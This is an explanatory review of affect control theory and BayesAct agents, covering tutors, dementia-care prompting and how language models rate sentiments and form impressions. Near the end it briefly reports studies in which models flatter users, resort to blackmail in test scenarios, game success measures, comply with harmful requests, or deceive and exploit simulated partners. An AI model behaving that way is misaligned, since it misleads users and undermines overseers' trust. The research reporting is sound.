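People may treat an artificial partner differently from a human one because they do not see it as having the identity its designer chose. BayesAct's first tutoring program represented its own identity as "tutor" and chose its manner to match. A student who saw it as a chatbot would have judged the same remarks by a different standard. The program would have been slow to detect this, because it held its own identity almost fixed and had no separate estimate of how the student saw it.

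The equation for an actor's goodness gives an idea of how much this could matter. In recent American ratings, "a chatbot" has the profile [0.09, −0.07, 0.74]. If it takes the professor's place in the earlier example, the squared gaps in goodness are:

| Act towards the student | Professor | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| suggests something | less than 0.01 | 0.40 |
| commands | 2.3 | 0.34 |

A command is well out of character for a professor, but it suits a chatbot about as well as a suggestion does, because a suggestion seems slightly too nice for something people feel neutral about. This is only one of the nine differences in deflection, but an agent that misjudges its own status could choose the wrong level of politeness.

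### How people feel about machines

For *Affect Control Theory as a Foundation for Socially Intelligent Systems* (2004), Troyer had 15 people rate "computer" and a few things computers do. The human identity rated closest to "computer" was "academic". The human action closest to freezing was begging, and the closest to producing a runtime error was laughing at someone. Troyer put these human stand-ins into Interact, which predicted that a user would see a computer that froze as a grouch and scold it, and would see one that produced an error as a delinquent and avoid it. The pilot illustrates how the theory could apply to machines, but the ratings were very noisy. The computer's average activity rating was −0.45, with a standard error of about 0.48.

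The theory also requires people to share such sentiments. Shank (2010), in *An Affect Control Theory of Technology*, analysed ratings of 80 technology terms by 174 people at the University of Georgia. They agreed roughly as much about how good the technologies are as earlier students had about human identities. They agreed less about power and activity. The standard deviation of men's activity ratings was 1.81, compared with 1.09 for identities in the Indiana dictionary. Shank nevertheless concludes that the consensus is comparable, partly because only seven of 480 standard deviations were large enough to suggest opposing camps.

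Ratings also varied with experience. Regular users of eBay gave it a potency of 3.04, while other people gave it 1.68. Users and non-users differed significantly in how good they thought ten of 17 technologies were, though the data cannot show whether people like a technology because they use it or the reverse. Newer devices also scored higher than the ones they replaced, such as DVD players over VCRs, so a machine's profile may go out of date faster than that of a social role like mother or doctor.

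Two later surveys cover labels that people might give an artificial agent. *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, Burns and colleagues, 2020) uses 59 Americans' ratings of 25 general terms. In *Predicting Affective Impressions in Human-Computer Interaction* (Shank, Hammond and Sajjad, 2025), 151 Americans rated more specific technologies.

| Label | Published | Profile | Closest human identity |
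|---|---|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | 2020 | [1.13, 1.41, 0.48] | white-collar worker |
| bot | 2020 | [−0.38, 1.10, 0.08] | bureaucrat |
| robot | 2020 | [1.27, 1.48, 1.16] | manager of a branch store |
| robot | 2025 | [0.69, 1.91, 1.32] | mayor |
| humanlike robot | 2025 | [−0.18, 1.50, 1.63] | divorce lawyer |
| virtual assistant | 2025 | [1.80, 1.60, 0.99] | education administrator |
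| chatbot | 2025 | [0.09, −0.07, 0.74] | unwed parent |
| spam bot | 2025 | [−2.54, 0.42, 1.66] | womanizer |

A company could call the same program a bot, an artificial intelligence or a virtual assistant. "Bot" and "artificial intelligence" are 1.5 points apart on evaluation, so the choice of name could change what behavior people consider appropriate for the program. The lower evaluation of "robot" in the later survey may reflect a change in feeling or just different raters, four-fifths of whom were women.

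Neither survey included ChatGPT or similar systems by name. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues report an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many had little or no experience of such systems. A short conversation with a chatbot did not change participants' wider sentiments about AI. This fits affect control theory's distinction between impressions and sentiments, although the experiment did not test the theory.

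### Do the equations work for machines?

The first BayesAct agents relied on the untested assumption that the impression-formation equations also hold for a computer. In 2025, Shank and colleagues tested this assumption by pairing 55 technologies with human identities that had similar profiles, such as a spam bot with a womanizer. About 400 people then read that either the technology or its human match "helps", "fails", "pleases" or "disappoints" a person, and rated how the actor now seemed.

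Two further studies, with about 240 people each, covered 27 other behaviours. They also reversed the roles, so that a person might threaten or obey the machine. The next table shows how often the equations' predictions came within one point of the average rating.

| Whom or what people rated | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| human, acting | 86.4% | 60.9% | 87.3% |
| matched technology, acting | 66.4% | 55.9% | 77.2% |
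| conversational technology, acting | 67.5% | 67.5% | 66.7% |
| conversational technology, acted on | 64.2% | 95.0% | 56.7% |
| moving technology (robots, drones, cars), acting | 81.3% | 88.5% | 72.9% |
| moving technology, acted on | 58.3% | 71.9% | 52.1% |

Since the paired humans and machines started with similar profiles, the 20-point drop in accuracy for evaluation suggests that people respond differently to a machine than to a person who does the same thing. Earlier experiments by Shank found that a computer's behaviour usually leaves a less extreme impression than a person's. If that pattern holds, an agent that uses the human equations will overestimate how much its kindness or rudeness changes people's impression of it.

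Shank and colleagues consider the accuracy good enough to justify using the theory for human-computer interaction. But a margin of one point is generous, since it is almost the whole difference in power between a professor and a student in the Indiana dictionary. With a margin of half a point, accuracy fell to about 35 per cent for technologies and 45 per cent for humans. It would also help to compare the theory's predictions with a simple guess that impressions stay the same. That guess might do well in the case with 95 per cent accuracy because, as Shank and colleagues suggest, being spoken to may hardly change how powerful a machine seems.

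These findings all concern people's impressions. According to affect control theory, people also act to restore one another's identities. Shank and colleagues leave to later research whether people do the same for a machine's identity.

### The exam tutor

Hoey and colleagues tried their tutoring program on 20 people, mostly engineering undergraduates, in a pilot study during the early work on BayesAct. The program set multiple-choice questions from the Graduate Record Examination, an American graduate school admission test, and told students whether their answers were right. Students could reply by clicking on a ready-made remark, such as "You are an amazing tutor" or "Stupid computer program!!", and the tutor then responded with a remark. The profiles of both the students' and the tutor's remarks came from the survey of 37 people described earlier.

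Ten people used the BayesAct tutor. The other ten used a version that picked its remarks at random from the same set but was otherwise identical, including the four-second "thinking" delay. After about 20 minutes, everyone rated ten statements from 1 (not true) to 5 (true). A positive t in the table means that BayesAct users agreed more.

| Statement, shortened | t | Reported p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
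| The dialogue was simple and natural | 3.14 | below 0.01 |
| It gave awkward and inappropriate responses | −2.70 | below 0.01 |
| It would improve my skills in the long term | 2.49 | below 0.05 |
| I am satisfied with the system | 2.34 | below 0.05 |
| It was flexible to interact with | 2.18 | below 0.05 |
| It acted as if it understood my mood | 1.92 | below 0.05 |
| It acted as if it knew what kind of person I am | 1.55 | below 0.10 |
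| I felt emotionally connected with it | 1.00 | not significant |
| It was like communicating with a human | 0.87 | not significant |
| I enjoyed interacting with it | 0.44 | not significant |

A one-tailed test looks for a difference only in the direction the researchers expect, which halves the p-value. With two-tailed tests, the result for understanding the user's mood would no longer be significant, but the five above it in the table would be. Testing ten questions also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. None of the two-tailed results would pass it, though the result for natural dialogue would come very close. The correction is harsh when answers are correlated, as these probably are, so the overall pattern is still some evidence of a difference.

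The bigger problem is that BayesAct was compared with a random version of the tutor. After a wrong answer, the available remarks included "I wonder if you are just too stupid for this", and the random version could choose this one whatever the student had said. Its users rated it 4.5 out of 5 on average for awkward and inappropriate responses. Beating this tutor shows that BayesAct avoids some inappropriate remarks, but a tutor that always said something encouraging would too. A fair test of the theory would use that encouraging tutor as the control, because BayesAct's supposed advantage is that it adapts to the person.

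Mean deflection was 2.9 with BayesAct and 4.5 with random remarks. BayesAct chose its remarks partly to keep deflection low, so the difference confirms that the two versions behaved differently but doesn't show that students felt better.

The pilot also does not show whether anyone learned more. Users of the BayesAct tutor were more inclined to believe that it would improve their skills, but this is an opinion rather than a test result. Hoey and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small.

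### Handwashing with dementia

The other early application builds on COACH, a system that watches people with dementia wash their hands and plays a recorded prompt when they get stuck. The original COACH has no model of feelings. Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues tested it with six people who had moderate to severe dementia, alternating periods with and without the system (*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, 2008). With COACH, participants completed 11 per cent more steps on their own and had 60 per cent fewer interactions with professional carers, according to the systematic review *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*.

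These are practical outcomes, which the tutor study lacked, but they come from very few people. Some users also became confused or agitated. Researchers suspected that the tone of the prompts was partly responsible, since the recordings always sounded the same and a prompt that seems helpful to one person may seem bossy to another.

Hoey and colleagues therefore designed a version with BayesAct. It tracks eight stages of handwashing, from dirty hands to clean, dry ones, and whether the person knows what to do next. It uses deflection in place of an earlier model's measure of how responsive the person is to prompts. In this model, someone who has lost track will probably follow a prompt if deflection is low, and do nothing useful otherwise.

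In simulations, they compared this version with one that always prompted in the same fairly neutral manner, at [0.15, 0.32, 0.06]. The agent saw itself as an "assistant" and had to learn who the simulated person was:

| Simulated person | Profile | Result with the fixed manner |
|---|---|---|
| patient | [0.90, −0.69, −1.05] | as quick as BayesAct, and always finished within 50 steps |
| elder | [1.67, 0.01, −1.03] | significantly worse than BayesAct |
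| boss | [0.48, 2.16, 0.94] | significantly worse than BayesAct |

It makes sense that a former boss would not want to be prompted like a patient. But BayesAct's advantage comes partly from the model's built-in rule that high deflection slows people down. The simulation also tested only one fixed manner of prompting, and a warmer, more deferential one might have suited all three people.

### From simulated people to care homes

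Researchers then turned to questions they had to answer before a trial would make sense, including who residents feel they are. *Defining affective Identities in elderly Nursing* investigated this through interviews. In *Qualitative study of affective identities in dementia patients*, Konig, Francis and colleagues studied care-home residents with Alzheimer's disease, looking for identities that a computer could represent.

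Researchers also studied whether people recognise the feeling a prompt is meant to convey. If a prompt designed to seem respectful comes across as cold, the agent's calculations start from the wrong profile. *A study of elderly people's emotional understanding of prompts* (Malhotra, Hoey and colleagues, 2016) examined this with virtual humans, animated characters who give the instructions. Related work by Moojan Ghafurian, Julie Robillard and others, listed by the University of Waterloo, concerns how well online personalities align emotionally with older adults.

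Measuring a resident's identity was difficult. Many people with advanced dementia cannot fill in rating scales, and their relatives' ratings are an unreliable substitute. *Preserving the self with artificial intelligence using VIPCare* describes an earlier study in which family members' ratings agreed only moderately with the person's own. Relatives tended to describe the mother or husband they had known, which may not match how the person feels in a care home.

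### VIPCare

VIPCare, the phone application mentioned earlier, suggests to a caregiver how a resident may see their own identity, and the caregiver decides what to say. Because the application doesn't talk to residents itself, its designers don't need to know how a resident sees a talking machine. *VIPCare* (Francis, 2021) describes two focus groups and seven design sessions with 17 professional caregivers. Linda Francis and Ghafurian also interviewed the families of 13 residents at an American nursing home.

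One resident, called Jack in the study, had been a supervisor at a car factory and often behaved as though he were still at work. If a caregiver wants him to eat, VIPCare shows the caregiver the question, "How would you ask your supervisor to eat his meal?" If Jack ignores the request, the caregiver reports this, and the program looks for another of his identities that fits the reaction better. It may next suggest treating Jack as a father, because a father is more likely to ignore a begging child than a supervisor is to ignore an employee's polite request.

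The nursing home's staff already did something similar. They described a former teacher, called Bonnie in the study, who heard a call bell, thought a pupil was disrupting her class and demanded that the culprit stand up. Staff said knowing a resident's past helped them decide how to approach that person. This supports the idea behind the program, but it does not show that applying the idea requires equations.

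The developers also found limits in the program's suggestions. A resident may feel like a caregiver's grandmother, but the home's rules may forbid the caregiver from hugging and kissing her like a grandchild. The profiles come from American ratings published in the 2010s, while most residents were at least in their late eighties, so the developers think older dictionaries might describe their sentiments better.

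In 2024 they had still not evaluated VIPCare in everyday use. The pandemic had interrupted their work, many residents had died and many staff had left. Researchers have shown that a controlled trial is feasible with a different application, which suggests non-drug strategies to family caregivers. HealthDay's *Web App Helps Caregivers Manage Dementia Patients' Aggression, Agitation* reports that they gave half of 262 caregivers immediate access and made the rest wait three months, by which time the first group was significantly less distressed by their relatives' behaviour. This result is not evidence for BayesAct, because the application does not use affect control theory. In *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia*, Cannings, Brookman and colleagues (2024) experimented with the form of prompts, how finely prompts divide a task and how they hold attention,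 but did not use an affect control agent.

A waiting list would be a weak control for VIPCare because the program shows caregivers a short biography of each resident as well as suggestions. Staff had said they wanted this kind of biographical information, so if residents became calmer, the biographies alone might be the reason. A more informative trial would give every caregiver the biographies but only half of them the suggestions. It would count refused meals, episodes of agitation and doses of sedatives, and also ask caregivers whether they liked the program.

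## Do language models share human sentiments and form impressions as people do?

The agents described so far take their sentiments from surveys and mostly speak in prewritten sentences. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next word of a text from large amounts of human writing. In principle, they could rate any word without a survey and phrase a reply in the manner affect control theory prescribes. This would help only if their ratings and impressions resemble people's and an EPA profile can steer what they write.

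### Ratings of words

Combs, Dametto and colleagues (2025), in *Affective connotations according to LLMs*, had GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 rate identities, behaviours, modifiers and settings in American English, French and German. The models' ratings correlated strongly with human ones but tended to be too extreme. The models generally did better in English, though this varied by dimension and type of word.

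A model's ratings can correlate strongly with human ratings and still contain errors that matter to the theory, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose every rating from a model were 1.5 times the human one, so that a professor's evaluation was 2.55 instead of 1.7. The correlation would be perfect. But if the gaps that make up deflection grew in the same proportion, deflection would be 1.5² = 2.25 times as large. In BayesAct, the difference in deflection that made a professor's suggestion ten times as likely as a command would then make it nearly 180 times as likely. A designer could scale the ratings back down, but would need some human ratings to know by how much.

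A language model could also distinguish mothers from enemies and still misrate everyday roles, as a dictionary from the wrong culture could. For an agent that has to choose the right degree of deference, the average error on those roles, in rating-scale points, would be more informative than a correlation across the whole dictionary.

Combs and colleagues also found that the dimensions relate to one another differently in the models' ratings than in people's, which rescaling would not fix. For example, a model that tended to rate good things as powerful would rate villains as too weak, and an agent using those ratings would underestimate how forcefully a villain is likely to act.

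Newer models' ratings still differ from people's. *Cultura Ignota*, presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, compares ratings collected that year from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini with human ratings from 1980 to 2015 in North America, Asia, Africa and Europe. It finds the models "culturally distinct from human cultures across time and space". Their ratings can still correlate strongly with human ratings, because human cultures resemble one another and a model can broadly resemble all of them without matching any. Some of the difference may come from changes in human sentiments since 2015, which a new survey could measure.

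The broad resemblance probably comes from the way models store words. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied the list of numbers, or embedding, with which a model represents each word before it processes a sentence. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 models:

1. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of opposites and averaged the differences between their embeddings. This gave a direction in the model's space that runs from cruel to kind.
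2. They measured how far each of 301 words pointed in that direction.
3. They compared the results with a survey of 1,750 Americans, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale.

The correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. Three dimensions resembling Osgood's evaluation, potency and activity captured 40 to 55 per cent of the variation among the 28 scales, even though nobody had trained the model to use them.

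Kozlowski and colleagues also found that these meanings are hard to adjust separately. When they moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to call winter kind. The size of such side effects depended on how closely the directions for the two meanings aligned. A mathematical transformation that pulls the directions apart reduced the side effects, but it also lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20 per cent. A designer who tried to correct one sentiment inside a model would therefore probably shift others.

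The way researchers ask for ratings can also affect them. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares three ways of asking two models, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, for affect ratings of outcomes. The models rate each outcome in a separate prompt, one after another with their earlier ratings visible, or all in one list. The paper cautions that the list format alone could lead a model to spread its ratings across the scale. The format with earlier ratings visible is closest to a human survey, because people rate many concepts in one sitting.

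A model's stated ratings may also differ from what guides its behaviour. According to *Artificial Impressions* (2025), models' reports of their impressions of users are too inconsistent and too positive to be reliable. The researchers instead trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect how warm and competent the writer of a prompt seemed. These internal impressions helped predict the quality of the model's reply and how much it hedged. An agent's designer would have to check both the stated ratings and the internal impressions, since a model could rate "student" as people do and still treat students differently from what that rating implies.

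### Impressions of events

Besides a dictionary of sentiments, affect control theory needs a way to predict how events change impressions, such as how a professor seems after yelling at a student. In *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)*, Tak (2025) describes testing whether language models form the impressions the theory predicts, in work with Anahita Bolourani, Daniel Shank and Jonathan Gratch. They generated nearly 26,000 events that varied systematically in how pleasant, lively and powerful their elements were, and compared the models' impressions with the theory's predictions.

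Most models' impressions depended mainly on who the actor was, and little on what the actor did or to whom. But in the theory's equation for an actor's goodness, the act matters about as much as the actor's identity. A model that used only the actor's identity would give a professor the same score after a command as after a suggestion. An agent that relied on such a model would therefore have no reason to prefer the suggestion to protect the professor's image.

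The team also examined how models change when they are trained further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions* compares several models derived from Llama 3 in this way (Llama-Instruct, Tulu 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill), with GPT-4 as a baseline. The extra training had no consistent effect. Tak reports that it made some models more extreme and moved others further from the theory's predictions. A developer who retrains an agent's underlying model could therefore change the agent's social judgements without intending to.

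This test compared models with the theory's equations, not with people's reactions to the same events. The equations are based on little data for meek or quiet behaviours, which the synthetic events probably include, and Shank and colleagues found them least accurate at predicting how powerful a human actor seems. Where a model and the equations disagree about power, the model could be closer to people's judgements.

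Errors in the equations are much less likely to explain the main result. People in several countries think worse of someone who does something cruel, so a model that barely responds to the act almost certainly differs from people. The size of the difference remains uncertain, and so does its scope, because the project concentrated on impressions of gender. A model might link gender mostly to the actor and still rate a professor who yells as less nice. If people rated a few hundred of the 26,000 events, researchers could measure the errors of the models and the equations separately.

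Llama 3 and GPT-4 are now old, and some later results suggest that models have become more sensitive to events. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compares people with OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, which rated their happiness after gains and losses. All of them gave higher ratings after gains. Outcomes affected the ratings only briefly in GPT-3.5, but for longer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Affect control theory also assumes that the impression left by one event carries over to the next. However, gains and losses are not social acts, and every model reported a higher baseline mood than people did.

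*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) reports a test in which 14 widely used models judged six described people, then judged them again with their names and pronouns switched to the other gender. The average rating was 4.22 before the switch and 4.21 after. The rank correlation was 0.943, the value that results when only two neighbours among six profiles swap places. The models evidently responded to the rest of the description and hardly at all to gender. But the test changed only the label on the person, so it does not show how much weight the models would give to an act and its recipient.

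### A dialogue generator from 2020

Before chatbots could write fluently, researchers tried to build the theory directly into a text generator. Asghar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Neural Dialogue Systems using Affect Control Theory*, linked three components:

1. **Sentence to profile.** DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets, estimated how likely each of 64 emojis was to accompany a sentence. Two people had given every emoji an EPA profile, and the program averaged these profiles according to the probabilities.
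2. **Profile to target.** The program treated the result as one person's act towards the other and used the theory's equations to calculate the best response.
3. **Target to sentence.** A second network, trained on about 220,000 exchanges from films, wrote a reply from the original sentence and the target profile.

In the second step, the theory can help a chatbot fit its reply to the relationship between the speakers. The sentence "I hate you" has the profile [−1.63, 0.85, 0.49]. Between two friends it causes a deflection of 17.09, and the target for the reply is [2.52, 2.52, −0.41], which is close to "care for". Between two enemies the deflection is only 2.21, because enemies expect hostility, and the target is close to "bellow at". A system that detected only the anger in the sentence would have no basis for replying differently in the two cases.

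The first step worked fairly well. Three judges assessed the profiles of 100 sentences and approved of 73.9 per cent. The last step worked much less well. Asghar and colleagues tried a standard network (Seq2Seq) and one that adds random variation to make replies less bland (CVAE). Only 23.1 per cent of the Seq2Seq replies and 27.6 per cent of the CVAE replies suited both the sentence and the target. For example, when asked to comfort someone who had said "I quit", the CVAE replied, "you can do better than me".

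In a test of the complete system, judges scored replies from 0 (bad) to 2 (good). An asterisk marks a score significantly higher than that of the baseline, a Seq2Seq network that did not use affect control theory.

| Version | Grammar | Naturalness | Emotional fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 1.48 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Seq2Seq, two friends | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| CVAE, two friends | 1.57 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
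| Seq2Seq, two enemies | 1.54 | 0.82* | 0.49 |
| CVAE, two enemies | 1.55 | 0.73 | 0.59* |

Emotional fit improved significantly in only one of the four versions, and the average reply in that version still scored well below 1, the score for "satisfactory". Asghar and colleagues suggest that the training data were partly to blame, since they used every film conversation for both settings, whether its speakers were friends or enemies. The result is little evidence for or against the theory itself, because the generator's replies often did not reflect the target and so cannot be used to judge whether the target was right.

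### AvataRena

Current language models follow instructions about tone far better than those networks did. Lithoxoidou, Eleftherakis and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Affective Intelligence in Virtual Agents Using Affect Control Theory*, used ChatGPT to write the replies of AvataRena, an animated life coach. DeepMoji picks the most likely emoji for the user's message. Interact then finds the behaviour with the nearest profile and calculates the response with the lowest deflection. The system turns this response into three adjectives and adds them to ChatGPT's instructions, for example to reply "in a positive, empowering and energetic manner".

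To test the system, Lithoxoidou and colleagues gave it 1,480 questions from a website where therapists answer the public, running each with and without the added instruction. They used DeepMoji to profile each of ChatGPT's replies and measured how far that profile was from the one the theory prescribed. They call this distance deflection, although it compares only the three values of the behaviour and leaves out both people's identities. The average was 14.76 with the instruction and 24.07 without it, a large effect (Cohen's d = 0.862).

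This result is close to circular because the score measures distance from the same target that the instruction describes. It shows that ChatGPT changes its tone on request, as measured by DeepMoji. If the theory had prescribed an insult, a model that followed the instruction would also have scored better than one that had not received it. No users took part, so the study cannot show whether anyone would prefer the steered replies. Whether low deflection is a good target is a separate question.

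The researchers' example shows how the target can go wrong. A message that DeepMoji matches with a broken heart emoji gets the profile [0.43, 1.33, 0.72]. Interact translates this into "grasp" and prescribes a response of [3.61, 3.25, 3.34], or "cheer". Someone with a broken heart would get an extremely positive, powerful and lively reply.

One likely cause is a mismatch of scales. Five volunteers rated the emojis from 0 to 5, whereas the theory's scale runs from −4.3 to +4.3, and the researchers seem to have used the ratings without converting them. A rating of 0.43 is presumably almost as bad as possible on the volunteers' scale, but slightly good on the theory's. Stretching the ratings to the theory's range would give [−3.6, −2.0, −3.1], which is very bad, weak and quiet, and much more like heartbreak.

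Converting the scale would not fix a deeper problem. The system treats the user's feeling as something the user does to the coach, whereas affect control theory separates emotions from behaviours and uses different equations for each. A person who confides in a coach is performing a fairly friendly act while feeling miserable. The theory could represent this as a heartbroken client who confides in a coach, which would account for both the act and the mood. Asghar and colleagues took a similar shortcut, but stated it as an assumption.

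The translation into adjectives loses more information. AvataRena divides each dimension into three equal ranges. The middle range, which has an upper boundary of 1.43, is labelled "apathetic" for potency and "indifferent" for activity. In the earlier example of an employee who corrects a boss, the boss's ideal response was [1.46, 1.34, −0.49], close to reassuring or counselling. AvataRena would turn this into an instruction to be positive, apathetic and indifferent.

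Judging by the scores, steering appears to have been imprecise. Lithoxoidou and colleagues define deflection here as an ordinary distance, but two profiles on these scales can be at most about 16 points apart, so an average of 24.07 is impossible. The figures are probably squared distances. If so, a typical steered reply was about 3.8 points from its target and an unsteered one about 4.9, while the profiles of a professor and a student are only 1.3 points apart.

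DeepMoji may also have misclassified many replies. It classified 84 per cent of the unsteered replies as "applaud" or "cheer", compared with 30 per cent of the steered ones. Lithoxoidou and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gives mostly positive feedback unless steered. Yet the unsteered replies they print are sober. In one, ChatGPT advises a user who suspects a boyfriend of cheating to trust their instincts and consider therapy. The steered reply begins with sympathy and also suggests a therapist. The unsteered reply scored 26.6 and the steered one 2.4, a much larger difference than a reader would expect from the two texts.

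Lithoxoidou and colleagues plan to analyse the therapists' replies in the same way, and then to run an experiment with people. The first step would help check the measure, because if experienced therapists also scored badly, the problem would more likely be the targets than the therapists. The experiment could include a third version of AvataRena that follows one fixed instruction, such as to be warm and calm. If users liked that version as much as the one steered by the theory, the theory's calculations would have added nothing.

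### When affect changes more than tone

AvataRena's instruction was meant to change only the manner of a reply, but affect can also influence what a language model does. The clearest evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. They extracted a pattern for each emotion from the model's internal activity on these stories, and could then strengthen that pattern artificially.

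In one experiment, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping someone to defraud the elderly. Sofroniew and colleagues converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. They then strengthened an emotion pattern while the model read descriptions of half the activities. Strengthening "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen one of these activities over another activity half the time, it would now choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

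Sofroniew and colleagues report that these patterns also affect how often the model flatters users, resorts to blackmail in test scenarios, or games the measure of success in a task. They stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything. The experiment gives researchers a reason to check whether AvataRena's adjectives have such effects, but it does not show that they do, because strengthening a pattern inside a model is different from asking it to sound cheerful.

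A text-only study found a more limited influence. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective*, gave models from eight families 15 sad news items in a row and had them fill in psychological questionnaires along the way. Depression scores rose, while scores for aggression and fear of criticism hardly changed. The models' knowledge and reasoning stayed largely intact, but their open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, changed substantially. Since the news items stayed in the models' memory, the gloomy questionnaire answers may just continue the tone of the preceding text.

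Xu and colleagues then let affected and unaffected models talk in groups. Affect spread between them, and the spread depended on which kind was in the majority. Some models started the spread, some absorbed it and others blocked it. When emotions converged strongly, the content also tended to be more biased and polarised. Affect control theory does not generally predict such contagion, because under the theory people with different identities should respond differently to the same remark. For example, a leader who hears a newcomer despair should reassure the newcomer rather than despair too. An experiment that gave the models such roles could show whether they follow the theory or just copy one another's moods.

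Roles can change how models behave. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) assigns high or low status to models in a conversation and measures their use of pronouns, how far they adapt their wording to each other, and how often they persuade each other or comply with harmful requests. The researchers also explained each effect to the models and asked them to limit it. When they asked a GPT model to show no effect, the rates of persuasion and harmful compliance fell almost to zero, whatever the speaker's status. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two much smaller models, these rates changed by no more than one or two percentage points.

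A designer who uses the theory to make an agent deferential would therefore need to test the agent's decisions as well as its tone. For a life coach like AvataRena, therapists could judge the advice in steered and unsteered replies without knowing which is which, and the test could include users who ask for help with something harmful. If the steered version were more pleasant but also agreed to more harmful requests, a measure based only on EPA profiles would show an improvement.

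## Does keeping deflection low make an agent aligned?

A life coach that became more pleasant but agreed to more harmful requests would be more aligned with its users in one sense and less aligned in another. Writers on BayesAct mostly use "aligned" in the first sense. Asghar and Hoey treat increasing alignment and decreasing deflection as the same thing, so for them a low-deflection agent is aligned by definition. They even call the strategies one robot uses to exploit another "manipulative or exploitative, yet socially aligned".

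People who call an agent aligned may mean that it is predictable, follows local norms, benefits the person it serves, or benefits the group around that person. An agent can meet some of these standards and fail others. A waiter who keeps refilling a drunk guest's glass is predictable, follows the restaurant's customs and pleases the guest, but he does the guest no good and endangers other people if the guest drives home.

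### The argument for low deflection

Hoey and his co-authors make the favourable case across several papers. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Shared sentiments contain working solutions to everyday problems of cooperation. Asghar and Hoey hold that if everyone follows them, the result is a social order that is best for the group as a whole, though not for each member. People feel good in this order and want to stay in it.
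2. Others can understand and accept an agent that follows the same sentiments. According to Hoey and colleagues, two parties who both do so, and who know each other's identities, need not plan far ahead. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* adds that the agent's moral choices would match those of its group, which would make them more acceptable.
3. Such an agent therefore supports social order without a rule for every situation. Many earlier emotional agents relied on rules that tied particular goals and events to particular emotions. In BayesAct, keeping deflection low is the one general rule, and surveys supply the rest.

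Keeping deflection low is attractive because it lets the agent cope with situations nobody planned for. In an example from *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, one doctor talks down to another. The second doctor's potency drops from about 3.0 to −0.1, and the second doctor looks exasperated. The first doctor can tell from this that something is wrong and roughly how to fix it, without anyone having written a rule about manners between doctors.

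### Do shared sentiments solve problems of cooperation?

Asghar and Hoey's prisoner's dilemma contains a counterexample to the claim that low deflection makes an agent aligned. Two friends who follow the shared sentiments both give and earn $20 in total, while two scrooges who follow the same sentiments both take and earn $2 in total. All four players keep deflection low. When a friend plays a scrooge, the friend earns nothing.

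A defender could reasonably reply that most identities are good, and that the friend's ideal act towards a scrooge is close to "reform", which might eventually change the scrooge's role. But cooperation would then depend on which roles people hold, and low deflection is compatible with any of them.

Asghar and Hoey's argument also does not establish that the resulting order is best for the group. They appeal to evolution, which could at most explain why such orders last, and a bad order can last too. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* describes how a powerful member of a software project may bully weaker ones until they are excluded, sometimes because of race or gender. Once the team thinks of this member as a bully, further bullying causes little deflection. Asghar and Hoey also think that people who bend norms help their species, because a group could fail under rigid rules. An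 agent that always confirmed existing sentiments would make norms harder to bend.

The claim that shared signals make an agent easier to work with has better support. Asghar and Hoey had pairs of simulated robots, with identities drawn at random from about 500, try to meet at the same goal. The pairs succeeded in 91 per cent of games when their messages arrived intact, but in 6 per cent when the noise was heaviest. The average reward per game fell from 1,403 points to 19.

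At the three lowest noise levels in the same experiment, however, robots that started out unsure of their own identity coordinated better than robots that knew it. The unsure robots quickly settled into contrasting roles, one stronger and one weaker, while the robots that knew their identity spent the opening moves trying to win each other over. Holding firmly to a role can therefore hinder cooperation. Being predictable also has a drawback, since the robots in the deception experiments exploited partners who followed the shared rules.

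Acceptance by a group also doesn't make a choice right. In the conformity simulation described earlier, ten mistaken companions make a participant 99.5 per cent sure that a correct answer is wrong. The model's assumption that other people are usually right can be false when a group is prejudiced.

### Whose sentiments, and about whom?

*Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* gives a doctor the profile [2.7, 3.0, 0.2] and a patient [0.6, −1.5, −1.3]. The patient scores 2.1 points lower than the doctor on goodness and 4.5 points lower on power. An agent that tried to keep both in character would expect the doctor to direct and the patient to submit. But a patient who questions a wrong diagnosis may be saving their own life. The deference study described earlier ranked whole occupations by the same logic.

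These numbers come from *Mean Affective Ratings of 929 Identities, 814 Behaviors, and 660 Modifiers* (Smith-Lovin, Robinson and colleagues, 2016). The raters were residents of Durham, North Carolina, and undergraduates at two universities in the American South, and few of the students had probably spent long as hospital patients.

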